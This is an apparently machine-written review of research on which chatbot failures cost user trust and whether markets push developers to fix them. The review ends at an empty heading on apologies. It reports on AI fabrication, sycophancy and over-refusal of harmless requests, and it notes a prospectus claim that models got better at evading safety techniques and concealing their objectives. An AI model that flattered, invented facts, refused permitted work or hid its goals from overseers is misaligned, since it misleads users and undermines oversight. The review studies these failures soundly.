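# Which AI errors cost user trust, and what that does to developers' incentives

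## Trust, reliance and five kinds of chatbot failure

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to produce plausible replies to almost anything a person types. These replies are often wrong. Chatbots invent facts, refuse harmless requests, flatter, ramble and lose track of what the user told them earlier. People use chatbots largely on trust, because they often have no quick way to tell a good reply from a bad one.

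That trust is worth money to the companies that develop chatbots, because they depend on subscribers and business customers, who may stop paying if they stop believing the answers. But unless users punish errors roughly in proportion to the harm they do, the market won't make developers fix the errors that matter. That users do this is an empirical claim, and it isn't obviously true.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

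*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on pilots, ship crews and plant operators, gives the usual definition of trust in a machine. It treats trust as an attitude in which a person expects an agent, human or machine, to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. For a chatbot, trust is the user's belief that the system will help them reach their goal when they cannot fully check it. Reliance is what the user does, such as accepting an answer, acting on it or paying for the service. Satisfaction is how pleased the user is with an exchange that has already happened, whereas trust concerns the next one.

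Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Time pressure, workload, effort and confidence in one's own ability also affect whether a person relies on a system. Lee and See cite a study of an in-car navigation aid whose errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew than in an unfamiliar one, where they had less knowledge of their own to use instead.

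In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students also described relying on AI systems whose accuracy they doubted. They thought human teaching assistants had more expertise, but avoided them for fear of looking incompetent. One explanation was "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". *PaperTrail* (2026) found a similar gap between trust and reliance in an experiment where 26 people in research roles edited AI-written drafts with two interfaces. The interface that showed which claims had support in the source papers lowered their trust in the model, but did not significantly change how much they relied on it. An experiment this small could easily have missed a moderate change in reliance.

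In older studies of automation, people's stated trust in an automated aid was only loosely related to their use of it. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected published correlations between the two and found a weighted average of 0.15, which means differences in trust accounted for only about 2% of the differences in use. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also looked at experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, and found that greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use.

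*Transparent systems, opaque results* is one exception. It reports correlations of 0.59 and 0.67 between trust and compliance with an aid, which would put the shared variance at 35% to 45%. Patton's average also compares different people, so it does not show what happens to one person's use after a chatbot fails them, which is what matters to a developer.

More trust does not always help the user either. In an experiment with dermatologists, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that trust explained 5.8% of the variance in reliance. The more trusting doctors were more likely to abandon a wrong diagnosis for the AI's right one, but also less likely to stand by a right diagnosis when the AI was wrong.

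### Calibrated trust, with numbers

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as overreliance on a machine and disuse as neglect of a machine that would have helped. False alarms are a common cause of disuse. Their third term, abuse, applies when designers and managers automate a job without regard to the people left working with the result. Lee and See give an example of misuse in which the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

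Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is on the task, which avoids both errors. Suppose a chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a user accepts 76 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 76 | 15 |
| User rejects | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 80 | 20 |

Overreliance is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. Underreliance is the share of right answers that the user rejects, here 4 out of 80, or 5%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses these standard definitions. Of the 91 answers this user accepted, 76 were right, or 83.5%. Accepting everything would have given 80%, so the user's scrutiny raised the share by only 3.5 percentage points.

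Now suppose a user accepts 80 answers picked at random, of which, on average, 64 will be right and 16 wrong. The acceptance rate equals the system's accuracy, so by a crude test this user is perfectly calibrated. But overreliance is 80% and underreliance is 20%, both worse than before. This user can't tell the good answers from the bad. Lee and See use a separate term, resolution, for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

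The table does not show why a user accepted a wrong answer, and some users would have made the same mistake unaided. For that reason, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. "Accept" and "reject" also describe chatbot use poorly. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that chatbot users rephrase, keep parts of several replies and can often check a fact elsewhere within seconds. The most important limit is that somebody has to know which answers were right. Researchers can arrange that in a laboratory, but nobody records it in ordinary use.

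### Five failures

Suppose a baker asks a chatbot what the law requires for storing flour, and it quotes section 14 of a Flour Storage Act that does not exist. This is fabrication, a plausible false statement presented as fact. Many researchers call it hallucination.

Next she describes her plan for a second shop, which depends on a loan that, by her own figures, she could not repay. The chatbot praises the plan as bold and well thought through. This is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism.

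A chatbot is verbose when its answer is longer than the request needs. For example, a baker asks how many grams there are in an ounce, and the chatbot puts the answer, 28.35, at the end of six paragraphs on the history of weights.

Forgetting is a failure to use what the user said earlier, in the same conversation or a previous one. At noon the baker tells the chatbot that a regular customer has a nut allergy. At four she asks for a cake recipe for that customer, and it gives her one made with ground almonds, which endangers the customer rather than the user.

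Refusal, where the system declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge or because of a policy, fits awkwardly on this list because it is sometimes correct. Suppose the baker asks which cleaning products she must never mix, and the chatbot replies that it cannot discuss dangerous chemicals. That is an over-refusal, since the question was harmless and answerable. She then asks what a rival bakery earned last year, and the chatbot replies that no reliable figure is available. If that is true, the refusal is correct. She gets no answer either time, and may well count both as failures.

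Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed hundreds of thousands of users' replies to chatbots. When people were seeking information, the chance that they would dispute an answer, relative to accepting it, was nearly three times as high if the answer contained a refusal. The figure does not separate proper refusals from needless ones. Fabricated and sycophantic answers, by contrast, feel like good service until somebody checks them.

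### From a failure to a better model

For lost trust to improve a chatbot, a failure must occur, the user must notice it and trust the chatbot less, use or payment must change, and the developer must change the model. This sequence can stop at any step, and the consequences depend on where it stops.

Users' displeasure can distort developers' incentives even when the chatbot hasn't failed. Suppose a baker asks how much her rival earns, and the chatbot honestly says it doesn't know. If she holds that answer against the chatbot, her displeasure pushes the developer towards a model that guesses.

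When users don't notice a real failure, the developer faces no penalty. The developer may even benefit, because a baker who believes the answer about section 14 thinks it was precise and useful. Lee and See describe how operators monitor a machine less often when they trust it highly, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults.

Users may also notice an error and forgive it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) collected people's accounts of fabrications they had encountered. Of these people, 49% said their trust had not changed, 20% reported a slight fall and 31% a significant one. Forgiveness can be reasonable, since one error after a hundred good answers should lower a well-calibrated user's trust only slightly. It may also depend on how predictable the error is, as well as how large. In the industrial studies that Lee and See reviewed, a small fault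 with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one, because operators could learn to work around the constant fault.

Trust may fall while use stays the same. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* said, "It made me a bit suspicious, but I still don't use ChatGPT any less." This is arguably good for the user, because a suspicious user checks more. But if use doesn't fall, the loss of trust may protect users without changing the developer's incentive.

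Finally, even if use falls, the developer may leave the model unchanged or change the wrong thing, because developers can't tell from a cancelled subscription alone why the user left. Users may also blame chatbots in general, so developers who had no part in the failure share the loss. Or the users themselves may bear the consequences. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a case Biswas and Lin mention, a court sanctioned the lawyers who had submitted fictitious rulings generated by an AI system.

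Only a small share of errors may lead to a cancellation, because some drop out at each step. Suppose, for illustration, that users notice 30 of 100 fabrications, half of those lower their trust, and one in ten of those losses of trust ends in a cancellation. The developer then loses one or two customers for every 100 fabrications. A user's dislike of a reply can also affect the model without any loss of trust or cancellation, because developers train models on preference data, which are people's judgements of which answer is better.

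### What the usual measures can show

Few studies trace a chatbot failure through to a change in the model. Most measure one step in that process, and a result at one step does not necessarily hold at the next.

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Trust scale | Whether a failure changed the user's attitude | Whether the user will act differently, or whether the earlier trust was deserved |
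| Satisfaction rating | Whether the exchange felt good | Whether the answer was right |
| Intention to return | What the user expects to do | What the user does once habit, price and deadlines come into it |
| Willingness to pay | How much a user values one system, or one repair, over another | Real spending, if the question is hypothetical; the choices of an employer who pays the bill |
| Actual switching | That a developer has lost a customer or some of their use | Which failure was responsible; the discontent of people who stay |

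Trust scales are questionnaires. In a typical one, reproduced in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), people rate their agreement with twelve statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I can trust the system", from 1 to 7. Several statements concern deceit or harm, but none concerns whether the system answers at all, stays on topic or remembers. A needless refusal could therefore infuriate someone and barely change the score.

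Satisfaction ratings are easy to collect but can be nearly worthless as evidence that a chatbot completed its task. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people read 150 conversations in which AI agents handled retail and airline requests from simulated customers, and separately checked whether each request had succeeded. Of the conversations that the readers rated satisfactory, 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so a good rating carried no information about success. The readers' ratings of whether a customer would return were no better. However, the readers were judging other people's conversations, and a real traveller left without a ticket would soon find out.

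People can also misjudge their own sessions. In *KnowSim* (2026), participants worked on maths questions with an assistant and took a test before and after. Those who gave higher quality ratings tended to learn less, with a correlation of −0.27.

Records of behaviour avoid the gap between what people say and what they do, but they can be hard to interpret. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that researchers use how often people follow the AI's advice as evidence about both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance. Chat logs often don't show why a user left an answer unchallenged. Biswas and Lin found that users visibly questioned or disputed 28.7% of the checkable answers they replied to. In the other cases, users may have believed the answer, checked it elsewhere, or not cared. The figure excludes answers that users didn't reply to.

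Switching to a rival chatbot comes closest to a loss the developer would feel, but it can be partial. Many people use several competing chatbots at once, which economists call multi-homing. After one bad answer, such a user can take every medical question to a rival and still pay both companies.

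## Three views of whether lost trust makes developers fix the right failures

Developers, philosophers and safety researchers disagree about how customers' reactions affect the companies that make chatbots. Some think customers pay for dependable work and go elsewhere when they don't get it, so developers have to make their models reliable, honest and, for the most part, safe. Others think customers like answers that agree with them or sound confident, so competition for their approval makes some failures more common. A third group thinks customers can do little about the worst failures, because the harm comes late, is hard to trace or falls on someone else.

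One person can hold all three views, about different customers and harms. People at Anthropic, which develops Claude, have argued for each.

### Customers pay for dependable work

AI users often name unreliability as a leading worry. Businesses have another reason to care, because they answer to their customers for what their chatbots say. If an insurer's chatbot invents a clause in a policy, the insurer has to deal with the resulting claim.

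Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said "It's actually really good for business to be safe" in a conversation at Stanford's business school that McDowell (2026) published. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which she described as risk-averse and wary of unpredictable models, and none of them asks for a Claude that hallucinates more. She said safety and commercial success were completely aligned until recently.

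In *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, Kahn (2025) reports a similar argument from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who speaks of "synergies" between safety research and models that businesses want. Alignment research tries to make models do what people intend, and interpretability research tries to explain why a model produced a particular output. Both help a company that needs a chatbot to follow its instructions. Many customers think Claude is harder than its rivals to talk into misbehaving, whether by revealing company secrets or explaining how to make a bioweapon. The same safeguards can prevent both, so a bank that pays to protect its secrets may also be paying for work that stops the model from helping a terrorist.

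Customers can discipline a developer only if they can leave, and some large customers have moved quickly. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, used only OpenAI's models in its Copilot office software until it found that Claude handled spreadsheets and presentations better. The design software company Figma built many of its early AI features on OpenAI's models, then chose Claude for a tool that turns typed instructions into working prototypes, though it still uses OpenAI and Google for other features. A business that pays by use reduces one supplier's revenue whenever it moves a task to another, unlike a consumer who subscribes to both.

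Microsoft and Figma moved for better performance, not because a model had failed them badly, but a supplier whose model makes things up could lose customers just as fast. Salesforce's customers in finance and health care pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. In December 2025 Kahn wrote that most businesses would pay more for even slightly better accuracy on essential tasks, though this might change as rival models became more alike.

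Losing customers is only one of the costs of an AI failure. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes says failures could do more damage as AI agents write code, use computers and act on people's behalf. Investors might then face legal claims, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and a loss of trust among business customers. If so, a serious failure would cost a developer more than a trivial one, which is what a good incentive requires.

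Users don't all have to catch every error. If a bank's engineers test a model thoroughly and the developer sells the same model to the public, careless users also benefit from that testing.

### Customers reward failures that please them

Customers who want an honest assistant may still reward a dishonest one, because flattery is pleasant and hard to recognise. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that people preferred and trusted a sycophantic model more, even though it made them less willing to repair a conflict with another person. They argue that this preference gives developers perverse incentives.

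Developers train models partly on users' immediate satisfaction, so if flattery raises satisfaction, training will produce more of it. Cheng and colleagues think it probably already has. Developers also have little commercial reason to remove a trait that attracts users and keeps them engaged. Finally, people may come to confide in the chatbot instead of in friends, which would make the problem worse because friends sometimes disagree. Cheng and colleagues say this last possibility needs more research.

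The same reasoning extends to confident fabrications, if users prefer them to an honest "I don't know".

Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that these incentives can wrong users even when nobody is harmed. Lange borrows from the law on fiduciaries, people such as trustees who exercise judgement over somebody else's central interests and must not put their own first. Lange thinks a company can become the fiduciary of people who use its AI assistant for weeks or months. The company can change how the assistant behaves and what it remembers. Users can't inspect the training or the company's tests, so they can't verify that the assistant serves them, yet they rely on it more as they tell it more about themselves.

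An employer has similar power over employees without being their fiduciary, so Lange also requires that the developer has undertaken, openly or by implication, to act in the user's interest. Lange thinks developers do this by designing assistants to seem attentive and concerned, which invites people to rely on them. Fiduciary law can enforce such an undertaking even where a contract disclaims it. The developer of a general-purpose assistant that someone uses for months and trusts with personal details would meet the conditions.

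A fiduciary owes loyalty, care, good faith and candour. For a developer, care includes finding out about harms that users can't see. Good faith limits the purposes for which the developer may change the assistant, and candour requires it to tell users about important changes. The argument about incentives rests mainly on loyalty, which forbids the developer from putting its interest in keeping users engaged ahead of their interests.

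Whether a developer breaches that duty depends on what it optimises. Lange sees no conflict in optimising measures of real benefit to users. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect substitute for these measures, and relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows that the ratings are misleading and does nothing because correcting the problem would reduce engagement. Optimising measures of engagement tied to retention or revenue creates a conflict directly, because it gives the developer its own stake in how the assistant treats people.

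Evidence that users are happy, or even unharmed, does not rebut this charge. A trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture from which she personally profits has breached her duty even if the venture succeeds. Lange thinks the conflict is harder to manage in AI than in finance because a commercial chatbot's engagement measure is also a training target, whereas a financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice. Lange therefore wants developers to separate the teams responsible for engagement from those that shape the assistant's behaviour, and to let independent reviewers examine training. If these measures can't protect the assistant from the conflict, the developer must stop the activity that creates it.

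Lange also doubts that users can protect themselves by leaving, because leaving does not guard against harms from choices the developer made for reasons unrelated to users' welfare. Fiduciary duties exist to protect people in that position. Lange's proposal is narrower than earlier ones to make digital platforms in general fiduciaries. Lange acknowledges that the legal scholars Khan and Pozen objected to the earlier proposals on several grounds, including that the duties would be hard to enforce at scale and that the fiduciary label might displace stronger measures.

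Dario Amodei accepts part of this view. He told Kahn that consumer companies tend to make money from people's attention through advertising, which gives them a reason to make products addictive. He thinks selling to businesses gives Anthropic better incentives. Lange, however, traces flattery both to the business model and to the use of human ratings in training, which reward agreement however the developer earns its money.

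### The worst harms fall on other people

Sometimes a chatbot does what its user wants but harms someone else. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with more than 100 expert contributors, gives the example of a system that helps a user create intimate images of someone without that person's consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm, while the user has no complaint and may trust the system more.

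An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $10 million and prevent $100 million of harm, but the developer would bear only $4 million of that harm, through lost sales and lawsuits. Omitting the safeguard would save the developer $6 million and make society as a whole $90 million worse off.

Bengio and colleagues argue that companies also have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. For example, a chatbot might write the software for an online shop and leave a security hole that criminals use two years later to steal the details of thousands of shoppers. Each shopper would lose a little without ever having used the chatbot, and the shop might no longer know which model wrote the faulty line.

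Careful buyers can miss failures too. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. These models scored close to more reliable ones on standard tests, so a business that compared scores would have seen little difference. Developers may soon find failures harder to detect as well. In the prospectus for its public share offering, Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It warned that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

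Competition makes this worse, because a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Daniela Amodei said at Stanford that safety and sales now conflict over timing. Her example was Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic at first withheld from most customers because of its potential for cyberattacks. Customers wanted it sooner anyway, but Anthropic resisted.

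Anthropic has argued that goodwill may not be enough. It endorsed SB 53, a Californian law that requires developers of powerful models to disclose how they try to avert catastrophic risks. Without the law, it wrote, developers "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the company will accept outside evaluators unilaterally, but will slow development of its most advanced models only if the whole industry does.

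Courts could make developers pay for harm to outsiders, and some experts expect liability to give victims basic protection. Bengio and colleagues are uncertain whether existing law can do this. Responsibility may be split among the company that trained the model, the one that built an application on it, the one that deployed the application, and the user. Victims would also struggle to connect their injury to a particular design choice, because developers don't publish everything about how they manage risk.

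Even clear liability might not give developers enough incentive to prevent the largest disasters. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate". A company can't pay out more than its assets and insurance allow, so once damages pass that limit, a disaster ten times as large costs the company no more.

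Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second kind of prospectus. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), however, the company is a public benefit corporation, legally required to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and a stated public purpose. It has this duty because its founders chose it, not because customers imposed it.

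### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions, to which the views predict different answers.

| | Customers pay for dependable work | Customers reward failures that please them | The worst harms fall on other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do users notice the failure? | Often enough, especially businesses that test models | Often not, because the failure feels like good service | They notice everyday errors, but seldom the gravest ones |
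| Do they mind? | Yes; they trust the model less and move work to a rival | No; they may trust it and use it more | Often not, if somebody else suffers |
| Does the cost reach the responsible developer? | Yes, through lost contracts, lawsuits and regulation | No; the developer gains users | Only a small part of it |
| Do the punished failures overlap with the dangerous ones? | Largely, because the same work fixes both | Poorly; users may punish honesty and reward flattery | Little; developers can fix what annoys users and leave the dangers |

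If users can't tell good answers from bad, they have no reason to pay more for good ones, a problem economists call the "market for lemons". Markets could still push developers to fix failures if professional buyers, journalists or outside testers noticed them on users' behalf. But some failures are visible only to the developer. Lange points out that someone reading a conversation one exchange at a time can't easily see a delusion grow over months, whereas the developer could find the pattern in data from many users.

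People may mind a failure only once they know about it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might stop preferring sycophantic models once they could recognise the sycophancy, just as they lose trust in a friend whose praise proves insincere. If so, better information would lead users to punish a failure they now reward. If they still prefer flattery after recognising it, information won't help much, and developers would have to act against their customers' wishes to fix it.

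Users may also blame chatbots in general for one developer's failure. Rivals that paid for better safeguards then lose business too, and have less to gain from being careful.

Even if users notice errors, mind them and penalize the right company, it matters how much the failures they punish overlap with the dangerous ones. The Amodeis' argument holds only if work on reliability also makes models safer in other ways. That's plausible for a model that ignores instructions, since the same fault could spoil a spreadsheet or let an agent delete a hospital's records. It is less obvious for a model that reliably helps a criminal. Users may even penalize a company for a safeguard if it makes the model refuse reasonable requests.

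## Do users notice fabrication, and do they punish it?

A user who keeps trusting a chatbot after it has made something up may have forgiven the error or may never have noticed it. The developer can't easily tell which, since the user keeps paying either way. If users forgive errors, helping them spot more will change little, but if they don't notice them, better checking could make fabrication cost the developer money. Experiments can distinguish the two explanations, because researchers can plant a false answer to see whether participants accept it, or reveal an error to see what participants do next.

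### How often people catch a false answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong 13 times, and in nine of those cases the participant submitted the wrong answer. Participants' confidence in these nine answers averaged 6.15 on a seven-point scale, slightly higher than the 5.97 for right answers they had accepted. They then tried again with prompts that challenged ChatGPT or asked it for more detail, but in 44 of 47 cases they ended with the same answer.

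In the main experiment, 308 American adults answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from "Theta", an invented system whose replies the researchers had prepared. Participants didn't know that half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

| Form of Theta's answer | Participants who accepted it when right | Participants who accepted it when wrong |
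|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was true. When replies had no sources, participants rated how well they justified their answers at 5.51 out of seven when the answer was wrong and 5.52 when it was right. Explanations also made people less curious. After a wrong answer, 65% wanted to ask a follow-up question if the answer came without an explanation, compared with 28% if it came with one.

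People accepted unexplained answers more often when the answers were wrong. This is probably because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so the wrong answer was often the one people would have guessed. The 78.2% therefore includes mistakes that participants would have made without Theta, and it doesn't measure how often people miss errors in ordinary use. The comparison between the four forms is more reliable because the researchers randomly assigned the forms to questions.

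Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants got the question right 37% of the time if they opened a source, compared with 24% if they didn't. Those who clicked may have been more careful anyway, and they still got nearly two in three of these questions wrong.

Theta contradicted itself in three of the twelve wrong explanations, and participants were also less likely to accept those answers (69.7%, compared with 83.3% for the consistent wrong answers). One reply stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. The contradictions arose by chance, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. Even so, most people accepted answers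 that they could have refuted by reading the explanation carefully.

### When users can search the web

Kim and colleagues asked participants not to do their own searches, but Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, let their 199 participants use any source they liked. Participants answered six four-option multiple-choice questions, each after seeing an answer from a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The chatbot was wrong on three. A button opened Google's results for the question, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

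Whether people checked an answer depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 people, 82 opened ordinary websites for every question and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check elsewhere and more likely to agree with wrong answers. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people looked at other websites, so they don't seem to have sensed which answers needed checking.

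People who visited a larger number of ordinary websites weren't more accurate either, which may be partly due to the choice of questions. Yazan and colleagues used the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question was which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, but the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants, which many web pages also give. Someone who checked could easily find the same mistake. Searching should work better against a pure invention, such as a law that doesn't exist, because no reliable page would confirm it.

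People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate. But they were no more accurate on the questions where they consulted these tools more, so the difference may come from the kind of person who seeks a second opinion.

Yazan and colleagues also varied the chatbot's tone. About half the participants saw a warm version, which gave the same answers with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!". The warm tone roughly doubled the estimated odds that participants would agree with a wrong answer, which would raise a 50% chance of agreeing to about 67%.

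The warm tone had no significant effect on accuracy. More agreement with wrong answers need not lower accuracy, because a person who rejects the chatbot's wrong answer may choose one of the two other wrong options. The effect on agreement was nearly as large when the chatbot was right, but narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057, against p = .030 for wrong answers). Warmth may therefore make people more agreeable in general, and the evidence for any effect is fairly weak. If the effect is real, a developer that makes its chatbot friendlier will also make its errors harder to catch.

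### What people do once they know

Surveys suggest that many users forgive fabrication, but they can count people who never noticed a fabrication as forgiving. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* surveyed 187 chatbot users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and found that 49% had not changed their trust. That 49% is a share of all 187 users, of whom 68% said they had met a fabrication, 18% said they had not, and 14% weren't sure.

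Among respondents who knew they had met a fabrication, the share whose trust was unchanged was between a quarter and 72%. It was a quarter if everyone in the last two groups reported unchanged trust, and 72% if none of them did. The survey therefore doesn't show whether most of the respondents who knew kept their trust.

Some people lost trust only when the survey showed them an example of a fabrication. One of them, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust." This person hadn't known to look for errors earlier, and so hadn't knowingly forgiven any.

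Other users responded to the risk by checking more. In the same survey, 38% said they always verified what a chatbot told them, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. One participant trusted the information completely when a mistake wouldn't matter, but only 70–80% when it had to be correct. Adjusting trust in this way is closer to calibration than to punishment. But people may exaggerate how often they check. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, nearly a third of participants never opened an ordinary website, even though they had a search button.

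### Algorithm aversion

Older research gives some reason to expect a harsher reaction. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had seen a statistical algorithm perform were especially likely to choose a human forecaster instead, even when they had seen the algorithm beat the human, because they lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake. If this aversion applied fully to chatbots, developers would have a strong incentive to prevent any error that users could see, and users would sometimes abandon a good system for a worse human adviser.

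Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that when people used an automated aid to diagnose faults, its failures affected their trust more than its correct recommendations did, so one bad answer could undo the effect of several good ones.

Later work found limits to the aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. In *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, people who learned the size of an AI forecaster's past error were less averse to the forecaster when the error was smaller, and not averse at all when it was small enough. Other researchers have described the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's.

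Chatbot users may tolerate errors that would have put them off a fixed forecast, because they can rephrase a question or keep only part of a reply. They also get less feedback than people who use forecasts, who eventually see whether the forecast was right. Someone who asks a chatbot about medieval tax law may never learn whether the answer was correct.

### What an error does to the price

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) used money to measure how much users punish errors. Their 577 American participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, depending on the group. Participants guessed whether each attempt would succeed before seeing the result, and at the end they saw a summary of the tool's successes and failures. They could hardly miss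 the errors, so the experiment comes close to measuring punishment separately from detection.

Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves. A successful diagram earned them $0.50. For each new diagram, they stated the most they would pay to use the tool, and the researchers drew a random price. If the price was no higher than their bid, they paid that price and used the tool. Otherwise they went without it.

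This procedure, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, rewards honest bids because the bid decides whether a person buys but not how much they pay. Suppose someone thinks the tool has an even chance of success, so using it is worth $0.25 to them. If they bid $0.35 and the price is $0.30, they overpay by five cents. If they bid $0.15 and the price is $0.20, they miss the chance to buy it for five cents less than it is worth to them. Bidding $0.25 avoids both mistakes.

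People punished the errors they saw. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five, and both drops were statistically significant.

The punishment was mild, however. For someone indifferent to risk, a bid of $0.27 for a possible $0.50 implies a 54% chance of success, and $0.21 implies 42%. During the demonstration, the tool had succeeded 90% of the time in the one-error group and 50% in the five-error group. A drop of 40 percentage points in the observed success rate lowered the rate implied by bids by only 12 points.

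| Errors in ten attempts | Success rate people saw | Average bid | Success rate implied by the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | $0.27 | 54% |
| Three | 70% | $0.24 | 48% |
| Five | 50% | $0.21 | 42% |

Algorithm aversion could explain the low bids after one error, but so could a dislike of gambling or people's doubts about their ability to write good instructions. Every group saw at least one error, so the experiment can't show how much the first one lowered bids. It also didn't include a human alternative to the tool, which a direct test of algorithm aversion would need.

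The weak response to further errors matters more to a developer. If customers reacted similarly when choosing a chatbot, failing five times as often would reduce what they were willing to pay by less than a quarter. That assumption is doubtful, because the participants were bidding cents for an unfamiliar tool, and a business that had suffered from a fabrication might react much more strongly.

### Errors on easy tasks

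In older experiments on automation, people searched for targets with an automated aid, and the aid's errors on easy targets did particular damage to their trust. Presumably, people who see a machine fail at something they find simple doubt that it can do anything hard. Anthis and colleagues also cite two newer studies in which people judged an AI system less accurate after it erred on an easy task than after it erred on a hard one.

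The researchers expected easy errors to lower bids too, so they had the tool fail on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. The average bid was $0.23 after easy errors and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .161). The experiment did not support the older claim, but it also did not rule out a true difference of a cent or two.

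The claim did hold for what people thought of AI. Participants expected AI to be significantly less useful after easy errors than after hard ones. This fits Patton and Wickens's finding that the reliability of older automation affected people's trust ratings more than their use of it.

Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, however, those who saw five easy errors bid significantly less than those who saw five hard ones. Anthis and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. People who know little about AI may be more surprised when it fails at something simple.

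Anthis and colleagues suggest that predictability may matter more than resemblance to a human. A calculator can't hold a conversation and does arithmetic far better than any person, yet people rely on it without hesitation because they know what it can do. In the experiment, the errors always fell on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams, so participants could learn the pattern. Fabrications rarely follow such a clear pattern. A chatbot may describe nine court rulings correctly and invent the tenth, and the user has no rule for telling which one to check.

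Errors on easy tasks may still harm developers more in ordinary use, because users catch more of them. People can tell much more easily that a chatbot has miscounted the letters in a short word than that it has misquoted a pension rule. The experiment removed this difference by showing everyone the errors.

### Can an apology win trust back?

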